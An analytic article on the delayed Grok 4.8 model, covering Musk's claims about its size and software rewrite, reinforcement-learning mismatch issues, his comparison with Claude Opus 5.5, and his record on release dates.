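Nearly everything known about Grok 4.8 before 10 November comes from Musk's posts on X, which news sites mostly repeated. His claims about its size and the software behind it are probably right, since he was in a position to know. His dates are less reliable, since he had just missed the one he gave for Grok 4.7.

### Two posts, eight weeks apart

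On 14 September, a week before Grok 4.7 came out, Musk wrote that Grok 4.8 would have 2.5 trillion parameters and that its developers were training it with a new C++ software stack. According to IT之家, training would end that week and reinforcement learning would begin. 凤凰网 reported that he expected the model to be a clear improvement.

On 10 November, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning after pretraining, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). If this was accurate, the model was in November at the stage he had expected for mid-September.

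The two posts don't contradict each other, because reinforcement learning may have started on time and still been running eight weeks later. But that would be a long run by recent standards, since the division did all the work that turned Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6 in only five weeks. More likely, pretraining overran, reinforcement learning started late, or both. Musk gave reasons for the delay but didn't say when reinforcement learning began, so we can't tell how much of the gap each reason explains.

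On 10 November, Grok 4.8 was still in training and about two weeks late by the pace of earlier releases. In July Musk had promised a new model every month for the rest of 2026, according to 量子位's *马斯克Grok重回牌桌！新模型性能追平Opus更快还更省，Token直接砍到1/4* (2026), but Grok 4.6 came 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 came 40 days after Grok 4.6. At that pace, Grok 4.8 was due between 26 and 31 October. In *2.5万亿参数 马斯克再谈Grok 4.8大模型* (2026), the Chinese technology site 快科技 also expected a late-October release.

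### How large Grok 4.8 is

The reported sizes of the recent Grok models are:

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 0.5 trillion | |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 1.5 trillion | 3 times as many |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.5 trillion | None |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | 2.1 trillion | 40% more |
| Grok 4.8 | In training on 10 November | 2.5 trillion | 19% more |

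The 1.5-trillion figure for Grok 4.5 has the best support, including Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. The 2.1-trillion figure for Grok 4.7 has weaker support, because 快科技 says only that people believe the model is that size.

Grok has not grown with every release, although the table may suggest it has. The Chinese AI outlet 新智元 wrote in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) that a model with 6 trillion parameters would be double the size of the base under Grok 3 and Grok 4, which puts those two at 3 trillion. Grok 4.8 is therefore smaller than Grok 4, which Musk launched in July 2025, and Grok 4.3 was only a sixth of Grok 4's size.

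A model's total size determines how much memory it needs. At one byte per parameter, Grok 4.8's 2.5 trillion parameters take up 2.5 terabytes. One of Nvidia's GB300 chips has 288 gigabytes of memory, so Grok 4.8 would need at least nine of them just to hold its parameters, while Grok 4.3 would fit on two. A larger model can also store more facts, and Grok answered more factual questions correctly when its size tripled between versions 4.3 and 4.5. But training can easily outweigh a difference in size. Grok 4.7 got slightly fewer questions right than Grok 4.5, although it has 40% more parameters.

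A model can also improve without more parameters. Grok 4.6 scored five points higher than Grok 4.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with the same number of parameters. In early December, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that runs some of its layers repeatedly. According to 新智元, it performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

Grok and Claude also can't be compared by size. Дорошенко wrote in *Прощавай, Python*, an article for the Ukrainian technology site gagadget, that 1.5 trillion parameters would put Grok 4.5 alongside models such as Claude Opus, but Anthropic did not disclose the size of Opus 5.

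快科技 reports that Musk described Grok 4.8 as a much larger model, but a 19% increase over Grok 4.7 is modest. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for roughly estimating the effect of such an increase. It splits a model's pretraining error into a fixed part, a part that shrinks with more data, and a part that shrinks with size in proportion to 1/*N*^0.34, where *N* is the number of parameters. Going from 0.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters cuts the size-dependent part by 31%, while going from 2.1 to 2.5 trillion cuts it by only 6%. The formula was fitted to models that use all their parameters for every token, so it is only a rough guide to Grok, but it suggests that if Grok 4.8 turned out much better than Grok 4.7, most of the gain would have to come from its data and training.

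### How much computation the pretraining needed

A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic in a pretraining run at

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for a given token) and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. To make a prediction, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6.

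Grok 4.8 is probably a mixture-of-experts model, like Grok 4.5, so it would use only a small part of its parameters for each token. SpaceX has not disclosed how many tokens it was trained on or how many of its parameters are active, but other developers' models suggest a range for the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or 5.5%. Kimi K2, released by Moonshot AI in 2025, uses 32 billion out of a trillion, or 3.2%. At those shares, Grok 4.8 would use about 138 billion or 80 billion of its 2.5 trillion parameters.

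If Grok 4.8 had 100 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, the run would take 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The next table keeps the 30 trillion tokens and varies the active parameters. Its last column assumes 50,000 chips that each complete 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, which is also a guess.

| Active parameters | Operations | Time on 50,000 chips |
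|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2 days |
| 100 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 days |
| 250 billion | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 10 days |
| All 2.5 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 104 days |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 50, although both describe a 2.5-trillion-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. Multiplying Musk's 2.5 trillion parameters by six and by the number of training tokens will probably overstate the computation many times over.

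Real runs take longer than these times because chips fail, developers test several designs first, and SpaceX was training other models too. But if the active share is close to the usual one, raw computation probably did not delay Grok 4.8 by two months. Musk's explanation points to the software.

### What the developers replaced

Musk said the developers had replaced JAX and SGLang with their own systems, written in C and C++, for reinforcement learning and inference. This was one reason development took longer, according to EconoTimes.

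JAX is an open-source Python library from Google for training models. A developer writes the model's mathematics in Python, and JAX derives the formulas for how each parameter affects the error. It also translates the calculation into instructions for the chips and divides the work among thousands of them.

SGLang is an open-source inference program that runs a trained model for many users at once, grouping their requests to keep the chips in use. When several requests begin with the same text, it processes that text once and reuses the result. This helps a great deal with agents, because their requests often repeat a long history.

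The rewrite was meant to remove layers of general-purpose software between the model and the chips. Before Grok 4.5 came out, Дорошенко described a plan to control memory directly and write code specifically for Nvidia's GB300. That is a reasonable aim, though the choice of programming language matters less than it might seem. JAX and SGLang already do their heavy arithmetic in compiled code and use Python mostly to coordinate it. The savings have to come from fitting the code to one family of models and one kind of chip, for example by letting chips exchange data while they calculate.

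The drawback is that the developers have to build and check everything themselves. JAX derives its formulas automatically, but in a new system somebody has to write and test the code that does this. A mistake in that code can make the model learn a little worse than it should without crashing anything, and it can take days of training before anybody notices.

Musk originally scheduled about three months for the rewrite. In December he said it had taken six to eight, and that engineers who had worked on the software for Starlink and for SpaceX's Starship rocket had helped, according to 新智元. His December account covers the software for training, reinforcement learning and inference. In his September post, he said Grok 4.8 was already training on the new stack, while his November post was about reinforcement learning and inference. This suggests that the pretraining software was ready first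 and the rest took longer than Musk expected, though he has not said so directly.

An invented example shows when a rewrite like this makes up for the delay it causes. Suppose one round of reinforcement learning takes ten hours, eight to generate attempts and two to update the model. Software that generates attempts twice as fast cuts the round to six hours, a 40% reduction. If the rewrite delays the model by two months, the developers finish that model sooner only if the old software would have needed more than five months of reinforcement learning (40% of five months is two months). A company that wants to release a model every month can't make up the delay on a single model, but it might over five or six. Musk expects new models to benefit from the rewrite gradually, according to 新智元.

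### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning needs both kinds of software, because the developers repeat the same cycle thousands of times:

1. **Generate.** The inference software runs the current model on a batch of problems, several times each, and records every attempt along with the probability the model gave to each token.
2. **Score.** A program runs the tests, checks the answer or asks another model to grade the work.
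3. **Update.** The training software adjusts the parameters so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. **Repeat.** The system copies the new parameters into the inference software, and the next round begins.

In one popular method, each attempt's score is its difference from the average for the same problem. If three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375, so each pass counts as +0.625 and each failure as −0.375. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero. SpaceX has not published which method it uses.

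The first step usually takes most of the time. An attempt at a long programming job may run for hours. The chips that finish early either wait for the slow ones or start new attempts with parameters that will soon be out of date. This is why the inference software matters so much to training, as well as to serving customers.

### Why the two programs have to agree

The third step assumes that the attempts came from the same model the training software is updating. But JAX does the updates and SGLang generates the attempts, and the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities even though they hold the same parameters.

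The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds a 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Chips keep more digits than this, but a language model does an enormous number of additions for each token, and two programs rarely do them in the same order.

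Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) how visible this can become, even within one program. He asked a model the same question 1,000 times, with the setting that always picks the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City. They differed because the order of the additions depended on how many other requests the server was handling.

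A different wording does no harm to a reader, but in training it means the update gives the wrong weight to words in the model's attempts. If the inference software gives a word a probability of 0.25 and the training software gives it 0.20, the word appears in the attempts 25% more often than the training software's probability implies. Developers can correct for this by multiplying the word's effect on the update by 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8.

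The correction gets harder as answers get longer, because the ratios for all the tokens multiply. If the two programs differ by 0.1% per token over a 10,000-token answer, and the differences are random in direction, they mostly cancel, and the programs typically differ by around 10% on the whole answer. If the differences all go the same way, they compound to a factor of about 22,000. Real differences lie between these extremes. Developers often cap the ratios so that a few odd answers don't dominate an update, but this makes the correction inexact.

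He also tested this in reinforcement learning. Without a correction, the model's rewards collapsed partway through training. Training stayed stable with a correction, and also without one when he made the two programs agree bit for bit.

Others have found remedies that take less compute. Qi, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced much of the problem to BF16, the usual number format for training, which can represent very large and very small numbers but rounds coarsely. Switching to the older FP16 format, which rounds eight times more finely, made training steadier and improved the results.

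Mixture-of-experts models have an extra weakness. A small part of the model, the router, selects which sub-networks handle each token, and when two sub-networks are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change the selection. The token then passes through different parameters, which makes the error larger. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by recording the router's selections while the model generates and reusing them in the update.

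This research gives SpaceX a good reason to write both halves itself, since its engineers can make them agree by using the same routines in each. It also shows how the switch could add weeks of delay. Every new routine is another place where the halves can differ, and a run can seem to be going well for a long time before it collapses. Musk named the rewrite as a cause of the delay but did not mention this problem, so whether it affected Grok 4.8 is unknown.

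### The new fine-tuning data

Musk also said that the developers had extensively revised the examples for supervised fine-tuning, but he did not describe the changes. The closest guide is the set of examples that Grok 4.5 wrote for Grok 4.6. According to SpaceXAI, these covered science, software engineering and office work, at different effort settings and in different agent programs.

Fine-tuning is quick compared with the other stages, but revising it can cause delays because reinforcement learning builds on the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what that model sometimes does already. If the examples teach the model to plan badly or stop early, it will rarely succeed on long tasks, and the scoring step will have few successes to reward. If the developers find such a fault after reinforcement learning has begun, they have to fine-tune again and start the loop over,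 or hope that more reinforcement learning will repair it. They had good reason to be careful, because the length penalty had made Grok 4.7 give up too early.

Better examples may also improve Grok 4.8 more than the 19% increase in parameters. Grok 4.6 is a decent precedent, but its developers also changed its supplementary training and reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of its five-point gain came from the examples.

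Musk said that by 10 November, Grok 4.8's evaluation scores were rising as reinforcement learning continued. This is encouraging mainly because it suggests that the new software works, since a serious mismatch between the two halves would eventually have lowered the scores. It is much weaker evidence of how good the model would be, because scores nearly always rise at this stage and Musk named neither the tests nor the numbers. He had said earlier that his team never tunes Grok for benchmarks, which he regards as cheating. 快科技 suspected that he was preparing an excuse in case Grok 4.8 scored badly.

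## 10 November 2026: what Musk said and what it shows

On 10 November a user on X asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5. Musk answered "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should be able to pass it, perhaps after another two or three months, according to 新智元.

According to EconoTimes, Musk also wrote that day that Grok 4.8, which was still in training, was a major departure from Grok 4.7. He said its scores were still rising, but he was not impressed by its current state.

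### How the press reported the exchange

News sites differed on whether Musk was rating the unfinished model or predicting how the finished one would perform. IBTimes UK reported it both ways, writing in its headline that Grok 4.8 "is" not as good and in its opening sentence that Musk said it would fall short of Opus 5.5. EconoTimes left out the comparison with Opus and reported only that the model was improving and that Musk was not impressed yet, so its readers could easily have concluded that a few more weeks of training might fix the problem.

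Musk's answer makes more sense as a prediction. Grok 4.8's scores were rising, so he could have told the user to wait for the finished version. Instead he said Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5, which suggests he did not expect Grok 4.8 to do so even after more training.

The accounts also differ on how firmly he spoke about Grok 5. 新智元 includes the word "perhaps" and a timeframe of two or three months, while IBTimes UK's summary says that Grok 5 "could overtake it within months". *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026) gives no date and omits "perhaps". It relies on a report by the site TestingCatalog, so it doesn't independently confirm the wording. Even the fullest version doesn't make clear whether Musk meant that Grok 5 would come out in two or three months or that it would have beaten Opus 5.5 by then.

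Most of the coverage treated the answer as a concession. IBTimes UK put "admits" in its headline and added that even fierce rivals can recognise excellence. Miranda (2026) had used similar language in October, when Musk said that Grok Bot would use Opus 5.5. The title was *Elon Musk dobla las manos y confirma que usará la IA*, where "dobla las manos" means roughly that he gave in. 新智元 found the answer blunt and asked whether Grok 5 could turn things around. Schock was more cautious, noting that neither SpaceX's AI division nor any independent tester had published figures comparing Grok 4.8 with its rivals.

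"Admits" makes Musk's answer sound like more of a retreat than it was. On 14 September, before Opus 5.5 came out, he wrote that Grok 4.8 would be a clear improvement and that Grok 4.9 might reach the class of OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级* (2026). He apparently did not expect Grok 4.8 to reach that class. Anthropic later described Opus 5.5 as roughly level with Fable 5.1, so anyone who combined the two statements would have expected Grok 4.8 to trail it.

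Musk had pointed to Grok 5 before when asked about Grok 4.8. In the September exchange, a user asked how close Grok 4.8 would be to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Musk replied that this would be Grok 5.

### What Musk left open

Musk did not say how far Grok 4.8 trails Opus 5.5. "Not as good" would be true whether users preferred Opus 5.5 in 51 of 100 comparisons or in 85, which correspond to Elo leads of about 7 and 300 points. A customer could ignore the smaller lead and buy the cheaper model, but would notice the larger one.

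He didn't name a test or a task either. In its developer's own tests, Grok 4.7 had beaten Fable 5.1 in circuit design and legal work, and Grok 4.8 may well keep those strengths. Musk's answer therefore doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would be better for a law firm's work. He also didn't mention price, which had been Grok's main advantage for most of the year.

It isn't certain which version of Grok 4.8 Musk was rating. Several were in testing by December, according to Schock, and in early October Musk had reportedly mentioned an especially fast one for the simple requests that make up most of Grok Bot's work. He presumably meant the strongest version, since it would be odd to compare Opus 5.5 with a fast model for simple requests.

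The user had asked about Opus 5.5, not the stronger Fable 5.2, so Musk was not avoiding a harder comparison. But if he was right, Grok 4.8 trailed at least two Anthropic models in general ability. His forecast for Grok 5 was also more modest than it may have sounded, because a model could pass Opus 5.5 and still trail Fable 5.2. In September he had said that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available.

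Musk does cite test results when he has good ones. On 20 August he shared a post showing Grok 4.6 tied with Opus 5 for first place on the Artificial Analysis Agentic Index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). The post gave both scores and the effort settings, so readers could check them. He had no independent result to cite for Grok 4.8. The model still had no public benchmark results at the end of November, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026).

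### How accurate his earlier ratings were

As an indirect check, the table sets three of Musk's past comparisons of Grok with Claude against the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The Grok 4.5 row uses the July version of the index and the others use version 5, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| When Musk said it | What he said | Scores | How the rating compares |
|---|---|---|---|
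| July, at the release | Grok 4.5 is "Opus-class" | Grok 4.5: 54; Opus 4.8: 56 | About right |
| August, weeks before the release | Grok 4.7 would surpass all existing models | Grok 4.7: about 41 (estimate); Opus 5: 44 | Too high |
| 14 September, a week before the release | Grok 4.7 is roughly equal to Opus 5.0 | Grok 4.7: about 41 (estimate); Opus 5: 44 | About right, perhaps slightly high |

The scores for Grok 4.5 and both Opus models are independent, but the Grok 4.7 figure is an estimate. If the true score was close to the upper limit of 50, Musk's September rating was too low.

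After Grok 4.5's release, Musk rated it more precisely in a follow-up post quoted by the newsletter God of Prompt. He wrote that "our internal assessment" put the model roughly level with Opus 4.7, though much faster. That placed Grok one version behind Opus 4.8, Anthropic's newest Opus at the time. God of Prompt complained that most people had skipped this second post. According to Latent Space (2026), Musk also put the model's usefulness to Tesla and SpaceX engineers ahead of its benchmark results.

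The narrower rating fits the launch results. 华尔街见闻's *马斯克Grok重回牌桌！* (2026) described Grok 4.5 as roughly level with Opus 4.7 in programming and ahead of Opus 4.8 on one test, DeepSWE 1.0. "Opus-class" was also accurate but vague, because it covers both versions of Opus and lets readers assume the newer one is meant.

According to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*, the August promise was a reply to the AI startup Cognition, which had written that Grok 4.6 surpassed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but was still slightly behind Opus 5 and Fable 5. Musk acknowledged that Anthropic might soon release better models, but he considered his company's training data strong and unique and said he would be surprised if any model outperformed Grok 4.7 in real-world use.

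Musk was wrong about token efficiency as well as the ranking. The Standard reported that he had expected Grok 4.7 to use tokens more efficiently than Grok 4.6. In independent tests, Grok 4.7 used far more tokens.

Musk's ratings of Grok were fairly accurate when a model was finished or nearly so, and much too high when it was still weeks away. This makes sense because a nearly finished model has test results, while a forecast depends on the remaining training going well. Training can go wrong, as when a length penalty reportedly delayed Grok 4.7. Three ratings of two models are too few to establish a firm pattern, and his older claim that Grok 4 Heavy beat GPT-5 can't be counted because outsiders could hardly test Heavy.

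His two statements on 10 November should therefore be treated differently. He could see Grok 4.8's results, so his rating of it resembles the ratings he got about right. Grok 5 was still to come, so his forecast for it resembles the August promise. Since the clearest error in the table favoured Grok, he is more likely to have understated Opus 5.5's lead than exaggerated it.

### Why the answer is credible

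On 10 November only SpaceX could run both models on the same tasks. It had previously compared Grok 4.6 and Opus 5 on its own engineers' work. Musk didn't say whether he had seen a similar comparison for Grok 4.8, but his reference to an "internal assessment" in July suggests that he receives them.

The answer also went against his commercial interests, since customers were choosing between Grok and Claude and SpaceX's shareholders read his posts. He could have ignored the question, as public figures on X usually do, or said that the model was still improving. People seldom say a competitor's product is better unless they believe it.

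Musk may have said it anyway to keep expectations low before a launch, so that the press would be impressed if Grok 4.8 came close to Opus 5.5. Something similar had happened in August, when Grok 4.6 seemed more impressive because people had written SpaceX off. Axios wrote then that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had defied "early obituaries" to rejoin the leading AI companies.

This explanation doesn't fit Musk's habits very well. He raised expectations for Grok 4.7 as high as possible a few weeks before its release, and lowered them only when the release was close. On 10 November he also called Grok 4.8 a major departure from Grok 4.7, which would be odd if he wanted people to expect little. He may have learned from the disappointment over Grok 4.7, but in that case he was being more careful, which makes his answer more trustworthy.

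A business motive is easier to believe. SpaceX was renting computing capacity to Anthropic under an agreement that 新智元 puts at about 325,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX also used Opus 5.5 in Grok Bot, so praising the model helped to advertise its own product. But this motive explains "masterpiece" better than it explains "not as good", because Musk could have pleased Anthropic by praising Opus 5.5 without comparing it with Grok. LatestLY reported that he had also called Opus 4.5 "outstanding" in December 2025, months before the companies announced the rental.

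The forecast for Grok 5 made the admission less likely to lose customers, since someone considering a switch to Claude may wait if they read that Grok will overtake Opus 5.5 in two or three months. Musk had also combined praise with a claim for Grok in December 2025, when he wrote that Grok was better at logic. That claim was about the present, but it was too vague to test. The 2026 forecast names a rival and gives a rough deadline, so outsiders will be able to check it.

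### How much each part should change a reader's mind

A statement is strong evidence when the speaker would be much more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. In terms of odds:

odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance he says it if true ÷ chance he says it if false)

The percentages below are invented, but they reflect the motives and habits described above.

| What Musk said | Chance he says it if true | Chance he says it if false | Ratio |
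|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.8 is not as good as Opus 5.5 | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| Opus 5.5 is a masterpiece | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Grok 5 will pass it in two or three months | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

Before the exchange, a reader who knew the test results might have put the odds at 4 to 1 that Grok 4.8 would be weaker than Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7 was probably about 17 points behind on the Intelligence Index, and Grok had never gained that much in one release. Musk's answer would raise the odds tenfold, to 40 to 1, or about 98%. If he often talked his models down before a launch, the chance of a false admission might be 10% rather than 3%. His answer would then only triple the odds, to 12 to 1, or 92%.

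The forecast is much weaker evidence. Musk has predicted success for nearly every upcoming Grok model, so he would probably have predicted it for Grok 5 whether or not it was on course. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that Grok 5 was on course would raise it only to about 55%.

"Masterpiece" falls in between, and readers hardly need Musk's opinion there, because independent testers had already measured how good Opus 5.5 was.

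## Mid-November 2026 onward: Grok 4.8 in testing and the forecast for Grok 5

Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 6 December, almost four weeks after Musk said it was not as good as Opus 5.5. SpaceX's AI division had published no scores for it and outside testers could not run it, so Musk's remark remained the best evidence of how the two models compared.

Musk's forecast of two to three months for Grok 5, counted from 10 November, gives a window of 10 January to 10 February 2027. By early December, his record with earlier dates was long enough to suggest how reliable this forecast was.

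### Grok 4.8 in Grok Bot

As of 10 November, Musk planned to give some Grok Bot users access to Grok 4.8 later that week, according to EconoTimes. Schock reports that Musk expected to need another one or two weeks after that to finish the model. If access began as late as Sunday 15 November and the work took the full two weeks, the model should have been ready by 29 November.

The limited access seems to have gone roughly to plan. Big Hat Group wrote on 29 November that two other sites had reported tests of several Grok 4.8 variants through Grok Bot. But the general release had not followed by early December, when the division's developer release notes still listed Grok 4.7 as its newest text model. It was also unclear which variant most customers would eventually get.

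Musk promised access to Grok 4.8 to only some of Grok Bot's paid weekly users, who numbered 800,000 in early November, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Users who get an excellent answer may not know which model wrote it, because the Bot can pass a task to other models, including Opus 5.5. Independent testers cannot run their benchmarks on Grok 4.8 because it has no public model ID, the name a program uses to request a particular model.

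Grok 4.8 could be valuable to SpaceX even if it trails Opus 5.5. Musk has called Grok Bot's costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue, Osmonbekov reported. Musk reportedly wants a fast variant of Grok 4.8 to answer most requests. If each of the 800,000 users gave the Bot 20 jobs a week, and each job cost 98 cents on Opus 5.5 (the list price for a million tokens of mostly cached input and a short answer), the bill would be about $15.7 million a week. If the fast variant could do four of every five jobs for 20 cents each, the bill would fall to about $5.7 million. The number of jobs and the 20-cent price are invented for illustration.

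The rumoured release date of 9 December comes from a teaser image on X. The person who posted it read the large, pale "9" in the upper right corner as the date. Schock found no independent support for this reading, and nearly all the coverage goes back to a single report by TestingCatalog. The "9" could stand for something else, such as Grok 4.9. If the rumour is right, Grok 4.8 will arrive 79 days after Grok 4.7, about twice the gap between Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7.

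Once testers can run Grok 4.8, the most useful number will be its score on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Grok 4.7 would probably score about 41, and Opus 5.5 scored 58. If Grok 4.8 gains ten points, as Grok 4.7 probably did over Grok 4.6, it will score about 51, still about seven points behind Opus 5.5.

### The size and training of Grok 5

Musk first described Grok 5 in detail on 14 November 2025, at an investment conference held by the fund manager Baron. According to 新智元, he said it would have 6 trillion parameters, work directly with text, images, video and audio, follow live video and build its own tools to solve problems. He gave it about a 10% chance of being artificial general intelligence (AGI). He promised that it would be the world's smartest AI on every measure, by a significant margin.

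On 8 April 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2, SpaceX's larger data center, was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5.

The table compares models of these sizes with Grok 4.8. The last row uses the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which one part of the pretraining error shrinks as the model grows.

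| | Grok 4.8 | Grok 5 at 6 trillion | Grok 5 at 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size compared with Grok 4.8 | 1 | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| Memory at one byte per parameter | 2.5 terabytes | 6 terabytes | 10 terabytes |
| Nvidia GB300 chips needed to hold it | 9 | 21 | 35 |
| Cut in the size-dependent error | | 26% | 38% |

Either cut would be far larger than the 6% the formula gives for the step from Grok 4.7 to 4.8. The closest precedent is the move from the V8 base model to V9, which cut the same part of the error by 31%. Grok's index score then rose sharply, but V9 also had better data, so size can explain only part of that gain.

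The drawback of such a large model is its running cost, which matters to a company that already finds Grok Bot too expensive. Grok 5's extra cost per answer would depend mainly on how many parameters it uses for each token. 新智元 points out that SpaceX has not published that number, the model's final size or the amount of computation in the training run.

Raw computation probably hasn't delayed Grok 5. If a 6-trillion-parameter model uses 4% of its parameters for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, pretraining takes about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations. On 50,000 chips that each complete 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, that would take ten days. A 10-trillion-parameter model would take 17 days. The true figures could easily be several times higher, but they would still be well short of the seven months between Musk's April post and his November forecast. The software rewrite is a more likely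 cause, although Musk has directly blamed it only for delaying Grok 4.8.

Musk has also changed the plan for Grok 5's training data. On SpaceX's 4 August earnings call, he said the model would train on all the data the company had produced in 25 years, with the aim of making it the world's best AI engineer. Records of rocket designs, failed parts and repairs would give Grok material that no competitor has. They would probably help most with engineering, where Grok is already strong, and less with the long command-line jobs it does poorly.

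Musk's expectations for Grok 5 have risen and fallen. According to 凤凰网, in September 2026 he thought it might surpass every existing model and named it as the model that would be AGI, with no mention of the 10% figure. Eight weeks later he said only that it should be able to pass Opus 5.5.

### Promised and actual dates

Musk and his AI company have announced dates for most recent Grok models, and they have missed nearly all of them.

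| Model | Promised for | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 5 | End of 2025 | Not out by 6 December 2026 | Over 11 months |
| Grok 5 | First quarter of 2026 | Not out by 6 December 2026 | Over 8 months |
| Grok 4.20 | 29 December 2025 to 5 January 2026 | In use by 17 February 2026 | Up to 7 weeks |
| Grok 4.5 | Mid-June 2026 | Released 8 July | About 3 weeks |
| One new model a month | July to December 2026 | None in October or November | 2 months missed so far |
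| Grok 4.7 | 12 September 2026 | Released 21 September | 9 days |
| Grok 4.8, for some Bot users | By 15 November 2026 | In testing by 29 November | 2 weeks at most |
| Grok 4.8, general release | By about 29 November 2026 | Not out by 6 December | At least 1 week |
| Grok 5 passes Opus 5.5 | 10 January to 10 February 2027 | | |

*Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks* (Çelebi, 2025) gives the Grok 4.20 date, and *Musk's Big AI Week* (Tech Times, 2026) gives the mid-June target for Grok 4.5. When these dates were announced, Grok 4.20 had already competed in disguise in Alpha Arena, a stock-trading simulation, and Grok 4.5's base model had finished pretraining. The release of a working model can therefore still slip by several weeks.

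For a model close to release, the usual delay is between one and seven weeks. For Grok 5 it is much longer, and one reason may simply be that the dates were further away. Comparing the wait Musk announced with the actual wait gives a more consistent picture:

| | Announced wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 10 days | 19 days | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 4 weeks | Up to 10 weeks | Up to 2.5 |
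| The software rewrite | 3 months | 6 to 8 months | 2 to 2.7 |
| Grok 5, from November 2025 | 4.5 months | Over 12.5 months | Over 2.8 |

The ten days for Grok 4.7 come from The Standard, which counted them from early September. Grok 4.5 would have a ratio of nearly five, but its target was less than a week away when Tech Times reported it, so even a short delay produces a high ratio.

Work at SpaceX's AI division seems to take at least twice as long as Musk expects. If his latest forecast of two to three months doubles to four to six, Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 between 10 March and 10 May 2027.

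### Will Grok 5 be out by 10 February?

Grok 5 will probably miss Musk's forecast window, but it has some chance of meeting it. The window is a month wide, so if Musk privately expects a release around 10 January, Grok 5 could slip by as much as Grok 4.5 did and still arrive in time. He also made this forecast after the hardest part of the rewrite, whereas he gave his earlier dates for Grok 5 before or during it.

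The later stages of training leave little time, though. If Grok 4.8 started reinforcement learning in mid-September, as Musk had expected, it had spent at least 11 weeks in the later stages by 6 December and was still not out. At that pace, Grok 5 would have had to finish pretraining by 25 November to be out on 10 February. The division took Grok 4.6 through its later stages in five weeks, but even at that speed Grok 5 would have to finish pretraining by 6 January. If Musk has not said by then that Grok 5 is in reinforcement learning, a release in the window becomes very unlikely.

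The version numbers point to a similar conclusion. In September Musk expected a Grok 4.9 before Grok 5. If Grok 4.8 comes out on 9 December and the division returns to its summer pace of one model every 35 to 40 days, Grok 4.9 would follow between 13 and 18 January, and Grok 5 between 17 and 27 February, just too late. But Colossus 2 trains several models at once, so Musk could release Grok 4.9 and Grok 5 close together. He could also drop Grok 4.9.

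There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that customers can use Grok 5 by 10 February. Musk's record with Grok 5 alone would justify a lower estimate, but the window allows for a short delay and the new software is in place. A limited test for some Grok Bot users is much more likely, and Musk might well count that as a release. Such a test still wouldn't let outsiders check whether Grok 5 had surpassed Opus 5.5, as the testing of Grok 4.8 has already shown.

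### Can Grok 5 beat Opus 5.5?

Musk's forecast looks more plausible without its date, because Opus 5.5 will not improve while Grok catches up, and Grok has improved very quickly. Between April and August 2026, it gained 16 points on the Intelligence Index from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, and another five with Grok 4.6. 24/7 Wall St. reported that Grok 4.6 was level with Opus 5 on the Agentic Index by 20 August.

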